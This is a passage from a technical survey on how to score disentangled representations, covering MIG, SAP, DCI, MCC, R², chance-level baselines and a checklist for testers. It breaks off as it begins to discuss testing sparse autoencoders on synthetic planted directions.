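where z is the factor's true value, ẑ is the prediction and the sums run over new data. A predictor that always answers with the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Other scales put the zero elsewhere. For factors between 0 and 1, Carbonneau and colleagues use 1 minus six times the mean squared error, because two independent, uniform random numbers have a mean squared difference of 1/6. On that scale a predictor that always answers 0.5 still gets 0.5.

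A linear predictor given the sine and cosine of an angle recovers the angle with an R² of only 0.61, because a linear function cannot reproduce the jump from 360 degrees back to 0. The tester can fix this by predicting the sine and cosine of the true angle instead, which gives an R² of 1 for both.

R² from all features together measures how much information is present and cannot detect mixing. The mutual information gap (MIG), from the paper that introduced β-TCVAE, compares single features instead. For each factor it takes the mutual information with the most informative feature, subtracts that of the runner-up and divides by the factor's entropy:

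MIG = (1/K) · Σⱼ [I(best feature; zⱼ) − I(second-best feature; zⱼ)] / H(zⱼ).

The mutual information gap (MIG) is 1 if, for each factor, one feature contains all the information about it and the other features contain none. SAP, a related score, also measures the gap between the two most informative features, but it replaces mutual information with the R² of a linear prediction from one feature.

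MIG is 0 for the angle because sine and cosine carry equal amounts of information about it. MIG is also 0 when four features share a factor, so it doesn't distinguish a factor spread over two features from one spread over many more. SAP was 0.6 in the test with four angles, but only because of where the zero point was. If it were moved by 45 degrees, both features would have an R² of 0.30 and the gap between them would be 0.

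Locatello and colleagues point out that MIG measures completeness, although it is often used as a disentanglement score. For example, if every feature is dead except the one that stores 32 × size + position, only that feature has information about either factor, so MIG is 1, while DCI's disentanglement score is 0.

That perfect MIG requires one bin for each of the feature's 192 values. Most programs estimate mutual information by sorting values into far fewer bins, often 20. Each bin then holds nine or ten neighbouring positions, and MIG falls to about 0.64. A tester should report the number of bins and repeat the calculation with a different number.

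### Looking for blocks between features and factors

The heatmaps in the graph papers show correlations among features. A matrix with features as rows and factors as columns is a better place to look for blocks, because it uses the true factor values. Here is an example for an object whose direction is stored as a sine and a cosine:

| | Size | Direction | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
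| Feature 2 (sine) | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Feature 3 (cosine) | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Feature 4 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Features 2 and 3 form a block because they represent the same factor. They would not form a block in a heatmap of feature correlations, because a sine and a cosine are uncorrelated.

Locatello and colleagues turn the matrix into a graph to find such blocks without judging by eye. Each feature and each factor is a node, and each matrix entry is the weight of the link between its feature and its factor. They delete all links below a threshold, then count the connected groups with more than one node and the factors that still have a link.

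In the example, a threshold of 0.3 leaves three groups: feature 1 with size, features 2 and 3 with direction, and feature 4 with colour. Any threshold above 0.10 and up to 0.40 gives the same groups. At 0.10, the links between feature 1 and direction and between feature 2 and size return, joining two of the groups. At 0.05, everything is connected. Above 0.45, direction has no links left, so the number of groups falls because its group disappears. The count of linked factors is therefore also needed, to distinguish this case from groups joining.

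No single threshold is correct, so the researchers plot the number of groups against the threshold. A long stretch with one group per factor is good evidence of separation. They also record when each pair of factors merges. Since the procedure deletes weak links first, two factors that are still joined at a high threshold share an important feature and are the most strongly mixed. (One sentence in the paper has this the other way round.)

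The groups depend on how the tester fills in the matrix. For a well-disentangled model trained on Shapes3D, object colour and size appeared the most mixed pair when the matrix held importances from boosted trees (decision trees trained one after another, each correcting the errors so far), but viewing angle and wall colour did when it held mutual information. Locatello and colleagues recommend computing DCI's scores from both kinds of matrix. This seems just as sensible for the graph, and a merger that appears with both deserves more trust.

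### Predicting groups from groups

Some networks have groups of features that are fixed in advance, and some theorems, such as those of Matthes and colleagues, guarantee recovery of the factors only up to an invertible transformation within each group. In these cases, the importance of a single feature means little.

The natural test is to train a flexible predictor of each factor group from each feature group. In the resulting matrix of R² values, each feature group should predict its own factor group well and the others poorly. If we don't know which feature group corresponds to which factor group, the Hungarian algorithm can match them.

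This matrix distinguishes the two networks, even though their heatmaps are identical. In the correct network, channel A predicts z₁ with an R² of 0.97 and z₂ with an R² of 0, and channel B does the reverse. In the network whose channels hold the sum and difference of the factors, all four values are 0.48. A predictor that sees both channels recovers either factor with an R² of 0.97 in both networks, so that figure alone would not show that the second network mixes the factors.

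Features that encode only one factor can still predict another if the two factors are correlated. For example, if two factors correlate at 0.8, a perfect copy of one predicts the other with a linear R² of 0.64. The tester can predict each factor group from the other true factor groups and use the result as a reference for how much prediction to expect from these correlations alone.

Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, describe an older version of the test that splits the features into two sets during training, one per factor, and checks only that neither set predicts the other's factor. A representation with no information passes, so the tester also has to check that each set predicts its own factor.

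Even the full matrix can miss two problems. Groups 2 and 3 might together determine the first factor although neither does so alone. A predictor trained on all groups except the first would reveal this. A group might also carry information not on the list of factors. This can show up as a low R² when predicting the group's features from its own factors, though noise also lowers that R².

Matthes and colleagues report a group-level measure, the Slot Identifiability Score, for autoencoders with two, three or five groups. They generated data in which each group of factors affected its own set of outputs, with a controlled amount of overlap between these sets, and penalised the trained decoder when several groups affected the same output. With little overlap, a low penalty reliably indicated that the network had recovered the groups. As the overlap grew, more runs got stuck in poor solutions.

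### Capacity and size

In DCI-ES, Eastwood and colleagues add two measures to DCI.

The first, explicitness, comes from training a series of predictors with increasing capacity, such as random forests with deeper and deeper trees. The tester plots each predictor's error on new data against its capacity. Let A be the area between this curve and a horizontal line at the lowest error the representation reaches, up to the capacity where it reaches it. Then

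E = 1 − A / [½ · (largest capacity − smallest capacity) · (baseline error − best possible error)].

The baseline is the error of a predictor that ignores the representation. Suppose the capacities are 1, 2 and 3, the baseline error is 1 and the best possible error is 0. If the errors are 0.4, 0.1 and 0, the area is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.3 and the divisor is 1, so E = 0.7. If the weakest predictor does as well as any other, E is 1. If the error falls in a straight line from the baseline to zero, E is 0. E can be negative if most of the improvement comes at the higher capacities.

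The second measure, size, is the number of factors divided by the number of features. It is worth reporting because larger representations tend to do better on the other measures. On photographs of the MPI3D robot arm, which have seven factors, autoencoders gave these results with neural-network predictors:

| Features | Informativeness | Explicitness | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 1.4 |
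| 7 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

Part of the gain in explicitness comes from the test itself, because a linear predictor with 500 inputs has far more adjustable weights than one with five. The "lowest capacity" predictor therefore has a different capacity in each row.

The importance matrix links perfect scores to recovery classes. When there are as many features as factors, perfect disentanglement and completeness mean that each row and column of the matrix has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. If the predictors are also exact, each factor is a function of one feature.

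Real scores are never all exactly 1, so the links are most useful for diagnosis. Near-perfect informativeness and explicitness with poor disentanglement suggest a linear mix. When Eastwood and colleagues mixed the seven true MPI3D factors evenly, the neural-network predictor gave 1.0 for both informativeness and explicitness but 0.13 for disentanglement. In theory disentanglement should have been 0, so differences of about 0.1 may come from estimation alone. With random forests, the explicitness of the same mix was only 0.72, because trees that split on one feature at a time need many splits to reproduce a sum.

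Explicitness predicted practical usefulness well. Across 30 representations, it correlated at 0.96 with average performance on 14 other tasks when both were measured with neural networks, and at 0.88 when both were measured with random forests. With neural networks, disentanglement and completeness correlated much more weakly with performance. However, every task was a simple function of the true factors and had to be solved by a low-capacity predictor, which is close to what explicitness measures. The result is not evidence that explicit features are easier for a person to interpret.

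### Controlled tests of the scores

When researchers compare scores on trained networks, they rarely know which score is right. Locatello and colleagues found that MIG and DCI disentanglement usually ranked models similarly. But they also showed two Shapes3D models that look about equally disentangled when one feature at a time varies. The first model had the higher MIG (0.66 versus 0.33), while the second had the higher DCI disentanglement (0.94 versus 0.77).

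Carbonneau and colleagues saw similar conflicts when they used 13 scoring methods to rank 36 versions of a β-VAE. To find out which scores were at fault, they replaced the network with formulas, so they knew exactly how each feature depended on the factors. Most of these tests used eight factors and 20,000 samples.

In one test, each feature was a weighted sum of its own factor and the next one. When the two weights were equal, the BetaVAE score was still 1. Computing this score involves holding one factor fixed, varying the others, and training a linear classifier to identify the fixed factor from how much each feature changes. The classifier could still do this because each factor left a distinct pattern across two features. Some other scores fell to 0, the same value they would have if every feature carried all eight factors. DCI was the best at distinguishing features that mixed two factors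 from features that mixed all eight.

In other tests, DCI with a lasso still gave over 0.3 for disentanglement and completeness when the features were pure noise, because some weights will always be larger than others. When each feature was an increasingly curved but still invertible function of one factor, lasso-based informativeness and SAP fell because they assume a linear relationship, and MIG fell because most feature values were in a few bins. When the tester knew only some of the eight factors, several scores, including Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score, penalised features that encoded the unknown factors. DCI did not, because features that predict none of the known factors get almost no weight.

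Carbonneau and colleagues conclude that DCI with a random forest is the best general choice. They also found that it was by far the slowest score to compute, and that a poorly tuned forest overfits, which lowers the disentanglement and completeness scores.

A DCI disentanglement score can depend more on the predictor than on the representation. On the MPI3D photographs, Eastwood and colleagues measured a disentanglement of 0.39 for a β-VAE and 0.84 for the raw pixels, both with random forests. With neural networks and SAGE, the β-VAE scored 0.46 and the pixels 0.22. A forest can base each prediction on a few well-placed pixels, which might explain why the pixels scored so high with forests. Raw pixels are a good baseline for any DCI score because they aren't disentangled in a useful sense.

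### Counterexamples

Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, constructed examples where a score does not match its own definition. The first has 11 features and 11 factors. Each feature has a share of 0.8 for its own factor and 0.02 for each of the other ten, which gives a DCI disentanglement score of only 0.6.

Entropy penalises many small impurities more than one large one. A feature split equally between two of the 11 factors scores 0.71, while a feature with only a fifth of its importance spread over the wrong factors scores 0.6, even though the equally split feature is surely harder to label.

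In *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024) propose a different summary called exclusivity, which is the largest value minus the root mean square of the rest. For the shares in this example, the mostly pure feature gets 0.78 and the evenly split one gets 0.34, which is the more sensible order. Their full score, EDI, applies exclusivity to mutual information, which they estimate by training a small neural network instead of sorting values into bins. This removes the need to choose bins but adds a training run that can go wrong.

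In another example, the first of two features captures one factor fully, while the second captures almost nothing and is slightly mixed. DCI disentanglement is 0.957 because the weak feature has little weight. This calculation doesn't scale each factor's importances to add up to 1, but doing so changes the result only to 0.960. The high score seems less of a flaw than Sepliarskaia and colleagues suggest, because informativeness would be low for the missing factor, but it is a good reason never to report disentanglement alone.

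The FactorVAE score fails more seriously. It also fixes one factor at a time, and it checks which feature then varies least compared with its usual variation. The counterexample uses three independent factors with equal variance and these features:

- y₁ = 0.5 z₁ + 0.4 z₂ + 0.5 z₃
- y₂ = 0.4 z₁ + 0.5 z₂ + 0.5 z₃
- y₃ = 0.4 z₁ + 0.4 z₂ + 0.6 z₃

The score is a perfect 1 because fixing z₁ reduces the variance of y₁ the most, fixing z₂ that of y₂, and fixing z₃ that of y₃. Yet z₁ accounts for only 38% of the variance of y₁, the same share as z₃.

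SAP failed in the opposite way. It scored 0.32 when two features equaled the 15th powers of two factors, even though each feature recovers its factor perfectly. MIG passed both of the paper's checks, but these only test whether each factor has a single feature, so the feature that stores size and position together would also pass.

### Information hidden in combinations

Mahon and colleagues identify two further problems. First, many scores match each factor to its most informative feature, so two factors can be matched to the same feature. The one-to-one matching in MCC avoids this error. Second, scores that examine features one at a time miss information that only a combination of features carries. For example, if the disc is large exactly when two independent coin-toss features differ, neither feature alone predicts its size.

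The paper proposes two scores to fix this. Single-neuron classification matches features to factors one to one and measures how much more accurately each factor can be predicted from its own feature than by guessing. Neuron knockout trains one neural network to predict a factor from all the features and another to predict it from all except the matched one. A large drop in accuracy means that only the matched feature held the information.

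On Shapes3D, a network given all of a β-VAE's features predicted the factors with 99.8% accuracy, whereas single-neuron classification reached 19.9%. Removing the feature matched to a factor reduced accuracy by only 8 points. Mahon and colleagues take this as evidence that the features are mixed. The results do show that single features do not hold the factors, but several features devoted to one factor would produce the same pattern. For example, an angle stored as sine and cosine would do badly on both scores, because the cosine alone still narrows the angle to two values. Removing all the features in a factor's group would be a fairer test.

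The researchers also checked which scores predict how well a classifier handles unseen combinations of shape and size. They left out every image with a certain combination, trained a model on the rest, and then trained a classifier to read shape and size from the model's features. If the two factors are separate in those features, the classifier should handle the unseen combination easily, since it was trained on that shape and that size in other combinations.

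Most models did poorly on unseen combinations. After correcting for guessing, the classifier using the β-VAE's features on Shapes3D identified shape with 96% accuracy on a random test set, but 33% on unseen combinations. For size, accuracy fell from 97% to 68%. MTD, which is trained with labels and sets aside a group of features for each factor, fell from 100% to 0% for shape. There were exceptions, such as shape on MPI3D, where the β-VAE dropped only from 91% to 89%.

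The classifier may cause some of the errors. Its training data contains no small squares, for instance, so it can learn that small objects are not squares even if the features separate size and shape perfectly. Mahon and colleagues repeated the test with a linear classifier, which cannot easily learn such exceptions, and it did worse overall. That is evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out, because a linear classifier may be too weak to read these features.

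Across all three data sets, single-neuron classification correlated most strongly with accuracy on unseen combinations (0.85), followed by neuron knockout (0.72), MIG (0.57) and DCI disentanglement (0.46). These figures partly reflect differences between data sets, because on dSprites and MPI3D every model's accuracy on shape and size together was close to guessing. On Shapes3D alone, single-neuron classification still had the highest correlation (0.85), but completeness (0.82) and MIG (0.80) moved above neuron knockout (0.71).

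### One rotation, many scores

Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Enriching Disentanglement*, compared scores on artificial representations with known defects. These are some of their results:

| Representation | BetaVAE | FactorVAE | MIG | DCI disent. | DCI compl. | DCI inform. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated factors | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Nonlinear function of each factor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
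| Constant | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The rotated factors score from 0.17 to 0.96, excluding informativeness, which is rightly perfect. Researchers could therefore present the same network as a near success or a near failure by choosing which score to report. The two lowest rows also show that a score of 0.33 can mean no information at all.

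Zhang and Sugiyama derive their own scores from a logical definition that requires each feature group to depend only on its assigned factor group. They prove that their modularity scores are perfect exactly when the definition holds, but this does not establish what a lower score means. Five versions of the score with the same perfect cases ranged from 0.05 to 0.80 for the rotation. The definition also assigns feature groups to factor groups in advance. This suits a network with labelled channels, but a network that learned the same factors in another order would fail.

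### Choosing a score

No score covers every property, so researchers should choose one that measures the property they are claiming. Carbonneau and colleagues also recommend reporting each factor separately and repeating the measurement, because training the predictors and sampling the data both add randomness. Locatello and colleagues found that most scores ranked models consistently with 10,000 labelled examples, but much less consistently with 100.

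| Question | Suitable score | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the representation contain the factors? | R² with a flexible predictor | raw pixels may do as well |
| Can a simple predictor read them? | linear R², or explicitness | depends on the type of predictor |
| Does each feature serve one factor? | DCI disentanglement, listed by feature | high values can hide pairs of mixed factors |
| Does each factor have its own feature? | DCI completeness or MIG | penalises angles and other factors that need several features |
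| Which factors share features? | thresholded feature–factor graph | depends on how the tester measures importance |
| Does each group carry only its own factors? | R² between groups, plus prediction from all other groups | needs a reference value if factors are correlated |

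## Checking that a score is not an artefact

Even a well-chosen score can be too high or too low for reasons unrelated to the network. The factors may be correlated in the test data, the representation may lack some of them, or the tester may have too few samples. In a paper at the UAI conference in August 2026, Joshi and colleagues measured these effects on representations they built from formulas.

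In most experiments they drew 1,000 samples of five factors and averaged the scores over five random draws. They ask four things of a score:

1. It does not change when only the correlations among the factors change.
2. It is 1 if the representation keeps every factor that can vary independently, and lower if any of these is missing.
3. It does not change when a network stores the same factors, equally well separated, in more features.
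4. It is close to 0 for a representation that carries no information about the factors.

In their summary, MCC fails all four. R² meets the first and the last, and DCI disentanglement meets none completely.

These results come from formulas, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does in trained networks. Joshi and colleagues also left out representations with random noise, such as VAE samples, and categorical factors, such as shape in dSprites.

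### Correlated factors

Correlation between factors can make a mixed representation look almost perfect. Suppose z₁ and z₂ each have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is ρ, and a network has these two features:

y₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and y₂ = z₁ + 2z₂.

The covariance of y₁ with z₁ is 2 + ρ, and the variance of y₁ is 4 + 1 + 4ρ. Therefore

corr(y₁, z₁) = (2 + ρ) / √(5 + 4ρ).

By symmetry, y₂ has the same correlation with z₂. Pairing y₁ with z₂ and y₂ with z₁ instead gives (1 + 2ρ) / √(5 + 4ρ), which is always smaller in absolute value, so the first formula is the MCC. The table compares it with the MCC of two other representations.

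| Correlation of the factors | 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂ | z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ | Two copies of z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.894 | 0.707 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.945 | 0.683 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.989 | 0.599 | 0.95 |

The first representation's score rises from 0.894 to 0.989, even though the formulas for the features are the same in every row. When z₁ and z₂ are nearly the same variable, almost any mix of them resembles both. The last column is even worse, because a network whose features don't depend on z₂ scores 0.95.

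The sum and difference don't follow this pattern. The correlation of z₁ − z₂ with either factor is √((1 − ρ)/2) in absolute value, which falls towards 0 as ρ rises, because the two factors cancel. Joshi and colleagues state as a general result that the MCC of a linear mix approaches 1 when ρ approaches 1 or −1, but their derivation covers mixes like the one in the first column, and the sum and difference are a counterexample. The VAEs that Träuble and colleagues trained on correlated data tended to learn roughly a sum and a difference, so this case does occur in practice. No fixed correction for correlation would therefore work for every network.

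In the simulations, mixed representations reached an MCC of 0.97. The gap between their MCC and that of a correct representation narrowed as ρ increased, and it narrowed more when there were more factors.

When factors are correlated, Joshi and colleagues recommend predicting each factor from all features together and reporting R², because correlation does not change its value for an invertible linear mix. But this R² avoids false alarms about mixing only because it can't detect mixing at all, so it can't show whether the features separate the factors.

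The correlation problem returns if a tester computes R² from one feature at a time. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) warn about this in *The third pillar of causal analysis?* for factors that partly cause one another. If z₂ = 2z₁ + e, where z₁ has variance 1 and the independent noise e has variance 0.1, a feature that encodes only z₁ predicts z₂ with an R² of 0.98.

DCI disentanglement stays at 0.08, a low score, for the mixed features in the example at any correlation below 1. A linear predictor always recovers z₁ as (2y₁ − y₂)/3, so y₁ gets two thirds of the importance and y₂ one third. Joshi and colleagues also found values near zero for mixed representations and count them as false negatives, because no information is lost. That is fair if the aim was to recover the factors up to a linear mix, but a low score is correct if the aim was one factor per feature. Joshi and colleagues also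 call some of these mixes moderate based only on a low condition number, which does not rule out thorough mixing.

Some scores penalise a correct representation when the factors are correlated. With five or more factors, MIG fell from about 0.8 to 0.2 as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.99, even though each feature was a rescaled copy of one factor. The RDC version of MCC fell similarly.

The most direct remedy is to score the network on data whose factors are uncorrelated, even if they were correlated in the training data. *Shapes3D* and *dSprites* make this easy because they contain every combination of factor values. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022), Funke and colleagues, and Hu and Chen all report such scores. Funke and colleagues trained on face photographs with attributes correlated at 0.8 and tested without the correlation. Their conditional requirement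 gave a DCI disentanglement of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for the next best training objective.

With collected data, the tester can make the factors uncorrelated by drawing equally many inputs for each combination of factor values, provided that every combination occurs. Even on uncorrelated test data, though, scores over all factors did not reveal the mixing that Träuble and colleagues found. When they scored only the two factors that were correlated in training, DCI was the only metric that clearly tracked the mixing.

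If the tester can't obtain uncorrelated data, they can condition on the other factors instead. For their T-MEX score, Yao and colleagues test whether each feature is independent of each factor, given all the other factors. The score is the number of results that differ from the expected pattern, so 0 is best. In the example, y₁ still depends on z₂ when z₁ is fixed, so the test can reveal that y₁ mixes the two factors as long as the correlation between them is below 1.

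Errors in the individual tests affect the T-MEX score. With ten features and ten factors, a correct representation should show 10 dependences and 90 independences. If each test wrongly reports a dependence 5% of the time and misses a real one 10% of the time, the expected score is 0.05 · 90 + 0.1 · 10 = 5.5, not 0. Yao and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni–Holm correction, which makes each test stricter as the number of tests grows. With 100 tests, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.0005 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the p-values come from shuffling, this requires at least 1,999 shuffles, because fewer can't produce a value that small.

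### Missing and redundant factors

When nine of ten factors are missing, MCC stays at 1, but R² averaged over all ten factors falls to about 0.1, which makes the loss obvious.

Joshi and colleagues give conflicting accounts of what happens to DCI disentanglement when the features are missing a factor. In their proof and first figure the score stays at 1, but in a later figure it falls steadily. The difference could come from how a program scales the importances. In the proof, no feature helps to predict a missing factor, so that factor gets no importance and drops out of the average. But many programs scale each factor's importances to add up to 1, even if the predictor found only noise, so a missing factor could still affect the score.

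Suppose a program spreads a missing factor's importance evenly over the features. With nine of ten factors present, each feature has a share of 0.9 for its own factor and 0.1 for the missing one, and the score is 0.86. With five present, the score is 0.35. With one present, it is 0, because the only feature gets all the importance for every factor. A perfectly clean feature can thus score 0 or 1, depending on one line of code. It is safest to leave out factors that the predictor can't recover on new data and list them separately.

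Features can leave out a factor without losing information if the other factors determine it. Joshi and colleagues made one of ten factors the cube of another, so nine features could hold all the information. R² and DCI stayed near 1 when the cube was missing, as they should. When the redundant factor instead depended on two others, as voltage depends on current and resistance, leaving it out did not affect MCC, but the other scores fell as they would if an independent factor were missing.

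They conclude that no current score detects when one factor is a function of others. For R², this may be partly due to the type of predictor. A linear predictor explains 60% of the variance of the cube of a normal variable, so if it predicts the other nine factors perfectly, the average R² over all ten is 0.96. It explains none of the variance of the product of two independent factors with mean zero, so the average is then 0.90, the same as if an independent factor were missing. A flexible predictor with enough data should learn to multiply two features. Testers can check whether a factor is redundant by predicting it from the other true factors, without using the network.

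Redundancy can also lower DCI disentanglement for a correct representation. If a factor and its cube both count as factors, and each has its own feature, then each of the two features predicts both factors. In the worst case, each feature's importance is split evenly between the two factors, and the score is 0.83 with five factors and 0.98 with 20. This matches the simulations, where the drop was larger with fewer factors and did not disappear with more samples. With a linear predictor the score need not drop, because each factor is an exact multiple of its own feature and the other feature gets no weight.

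### More features than factors

Adding features can raise the score of a representation that mixes factors. When each feature was a random linear mix of five factors, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 at 1.5 features per factor to about 0.80 at ten per factor, although the type of mixing stayed the same.

Selection probably explains much of the rise. If each feature's weights point in a random direction among five independent factors, most features mix several factors, but a few lie close to one factor by chance. The best of five such features typically correlates with a given factor at about 0.69, and the best of 50 at about 0.90. A predictor that gives most weight to a few strong features will mostly use these, and DCI gives little weight to the rest. MCC also rises, because it uses the best match for each factor.

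A score can also be misleadingly low when a factor needs several features. Joshi and colleagues encoded each factor first as a sine and a cosine, then as a larger group of features that each marked one interval of the factor's range. MCC fell from about 0.85 with two features per factor to 0.65 with ten, even though each group determined its factor (to within one interval for the larger groups). DCI disentanglement correctly stayed near 1 because no feature encoded more than one factor.

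The paper's opening figure lists R² as robust to extra features, but its summary table lists it as failing. R² also collapsed in one experiment where the features were nonlinear functions of the factors. Every score stayed the same only when the extra features were plain copies of correct ones. With two features per factor, however, all the main scores still ranked mixed and correct representations as expected, so the problem is most serious for much larger representations.

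### Scores that come from chance

A representation of pure noise gets an MCC above zero because MCC picks the best matches in a finite sample. The size of this effect follows from a short calculation. For two unrelated variables and n independent samples, the correlation is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. The probability that its absolute value exceeds t is very roughly e^(−n·t²/2). Among m unrelated features, about m · e^(−n·t²/2) should therefore exceed t by chance. The largest correlation lies near the value of t where this number falls to 1, which gives

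t ≈ √(2 · ln m / n).

When the features far outnumber the factors, nearly every factor can have its best match, so this is also roughly the MCC of noise. With 4,096 features, a common size for language models, and 300 samples, it is √(2 · 8.32 / 300), or about 0.24. (A more exact calculation gives 0.22.)

Joshi and colleagues derive the same formula but summarise it as a rule about the ratio m/n, calling MCC unreliable when the ratio is 0.1 or more. This threshold does not follow from the formula, in which m appears only inside a logarithm:

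| Features (m) | Samples (n) | m/n | Expected best match with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 4,096 | 300 | 13.7 | 0.24 |

The first three rows have the same ratio but very different chance levels. The first and last rows have nearly the same chance level, even though their ratios are 0.1 and 13.7. The paper's theoretical values all match m = 10, so the ratio there changes only with the number of samples.

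A more useful rule is to choose the highest tolerable chance level, t, and collect about 2 · ln m / t² independent samples to stay below it, where m is the number of features. For t = 0.1, that means roughly 460 samples for 10 features, 830 for 64 and 1,660 for 4,096. Halving t requires four times as many samples.

The paper's simulated scores are much higher than the formula predicts. At m/n = 0.5, with as many factors as features, pure noise reportedly reached an MCC of 0.83. For ten features and 20 samples, the formula gives 0.48. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to approximations that are loose for small samples, but a more exact calculation widens it. In that calculation, the best of ten unrelated features correlates with a factor at only about 0.4 on average, and one-to-one matching can't do better than giving every factor its best feature.

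One possible explanation is that the program computed the correlations on a held-out fifth of the data, which would leave four samples. With so few samples, all correlations from −1 to 1 are equally likely if the factors are normal, and the best matching of ten features to ten factors would average about 0.8. This is a guess, since the paper mentions such a split only for scores that require training a predictor. Until someone explains the figure, testers should measure the chance level on their own data instead of relying on the 0.83 or on the threshold.

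Noise affected other scores differently in the simulations. R² on new data stayed near 0 at every sample size, while DCI disentanglement rose moderately when samples were scarce. The RDC version of MCC gave the highest values, which stayed high as the sample grew. R² has to be measured on new data because a linear regression on m noise features and n samples has an expected R² of m/(n − 1) on the data used to fit it, reaching 1 when m = n − 1. With 4,096 features and 300 samples, the regression would reproduce any factor in that data perfectly.

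### A procedure for testers

The following checks cover these problems and need only modest extra computation, apart from the last, which needs more trained networks.

1. **Show how the factors are related.** Print their correlation matrix beside the score, and note any factor that the others determine. If some factors are correlated, compute the score on uncorrelated data as well, and look at the correlated factors separately.

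2. **Compute a null baseline of the same shape.** Replace the features with random numbers, keeping the number of features, factors and samples, and rerun the whole scoring program. Joshi and colleagues also allow a constant representation, but this does not work for MCC, because the correlations of a constant are undefined.

3. **Shuffle the factor labels.** Give each input the complete list of factor values from another input, chosen at random without repeats. This keeps the correlations among features and among factors and breaks only the link between the two. Repeat it at least 99 times and report the average and the highest score. If inputs depend on one another, as in video frames, shuffle whole recordings instead.

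4. **Score a random mix of the true factors.** Use as many mixed features as the network has, so that the reference reflects the same correlations and the same number of features. If the network scores no higher, the score is no evidence of separation.

5. **Vary the sample size.** Recompute the score on, for example, 300, 600 and 1,200 inputs. A score that comes from chance shrinks by about 30% with each doubling, while a real one levels off.

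6. **Report at least two scores that fail in different ways.** R² over all factors reveals missing information that MCC overlooks, and MCC or DCI reveals mixing that R² overlooks.

7. **Repeat the training.** Use several random starts and give the spread, along with the number of runs.

Suppose a network with 4,096 features gets an MCC of 0.31 on 300 inputs. If shuffled labels give 0.22 on average and never more than 0.26, the network carries some information about the factors, but chance alone would produce most of the 0.31. With 1,200 inputs, the shuffled score should drop to about 0.11, making the difference easier to interpret.

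Sample size also affects how stable each score is. In the simulations, Pearson and Spearman MCC were mostly stable by 100 samples when the features carried information, whereas DCI needed about 500. R² was least stable for features that were nonlinear functions of single factors, with a standard deviation of about 0.35 at 50 samples. Some programs for MIG and T-MEX returned no value with 50 samples.

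Agreement between two scores is weak evidence if they nearly always agree. Locatello and colleagues found that most disentanglement scores ranked models very similarly on dSprites and its variants with added colour or patches of *The Scream*, but the rankings were only mildly similar on other data sets. It is more informative to combine scores that are calculated differently. Saulus and colleagues report three versions of MCC alongside R² and DCI, so readers can see whether a low MCC reflects lost information or only a nonlinear relation.

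Hu and Chen's results show how a single score could mislead. Methods that forced channels to be independent, without allowing for hidden styles within a label, had low mutual information between channels but predicted the factors poorly. Methods without such a constraint predicted the factors better, but their channels shared more information. Judging by mutual information alone would have favoured the networks that had discarded useful content.

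Too few training runs can hide a real effect. Jung, Lee and Hong (2025), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, train networks by swapping features between images and requiring the result to look realistic. On Shapes3D, their DCI score averaged 0.837 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.105. With one correlated pair of factors it was 0.798 ± 0.082 over three runs, and with two and three pairs it was 0.806 and 0.801. They conclude that the method is robust to correlation. But the scores vary so much between runs that the true effect of one correlated pair could be anything from a slight improvement to a drop of more than 0.1.

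The strength of the correlation is also unclear. Jung and colleagues give it as 0.1 in the text but as σ = 0.1 in their table. If σ is the width in the formula that Träuble and colleagues used, the correlation is about 0.94. They could have settled this by printing the correlation matrix of the factors.

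## Scoring sparse autoencoder features against planted features

Researchers can list the factors in a program that draws images, but they have no such list for a language model. They therefore often test their methods for interpreting language models on artificial activations, built from directions they chose themselves.

The method under test is usually a sparse autoencoder. Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition: the model gives each concept its own direction in the space of its activations, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. This does little harm while few concepts are present at once. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate directions. For an activation vector x, it computes

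f = σ(W(x − b) + c) and x̂ = Df + b.

The first formula is the encoder. It gives each learned feature a strength, and σ sets most of these strengths to zero. The second is the decoder, which multiplies each strength by its feature's direction (a column of D, with length 1) and adds the results. Training brings x̂ close to x while keeping few features active.

To make test data, a researcher draws directions d₁ to d_N, picks a few of them for each sample, and adds them up with positive strengths:

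x = c₁d₁ + … + c_N·d_N, with most of the cᵢ equal to zero.

The autoencoder gets only x. Papers call the planted directions "features" too, but they serve as the factors, because the researcher knows each direction and when it fires (has a strength above zero).

### Comparing directions

In nonlinear ICA, MCC correlates the values of features and factors over many inputs. Research on sparse autoencoders usually compares their directions instead, using cosine similarity. For two vectors of length 1, this is their dot product, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

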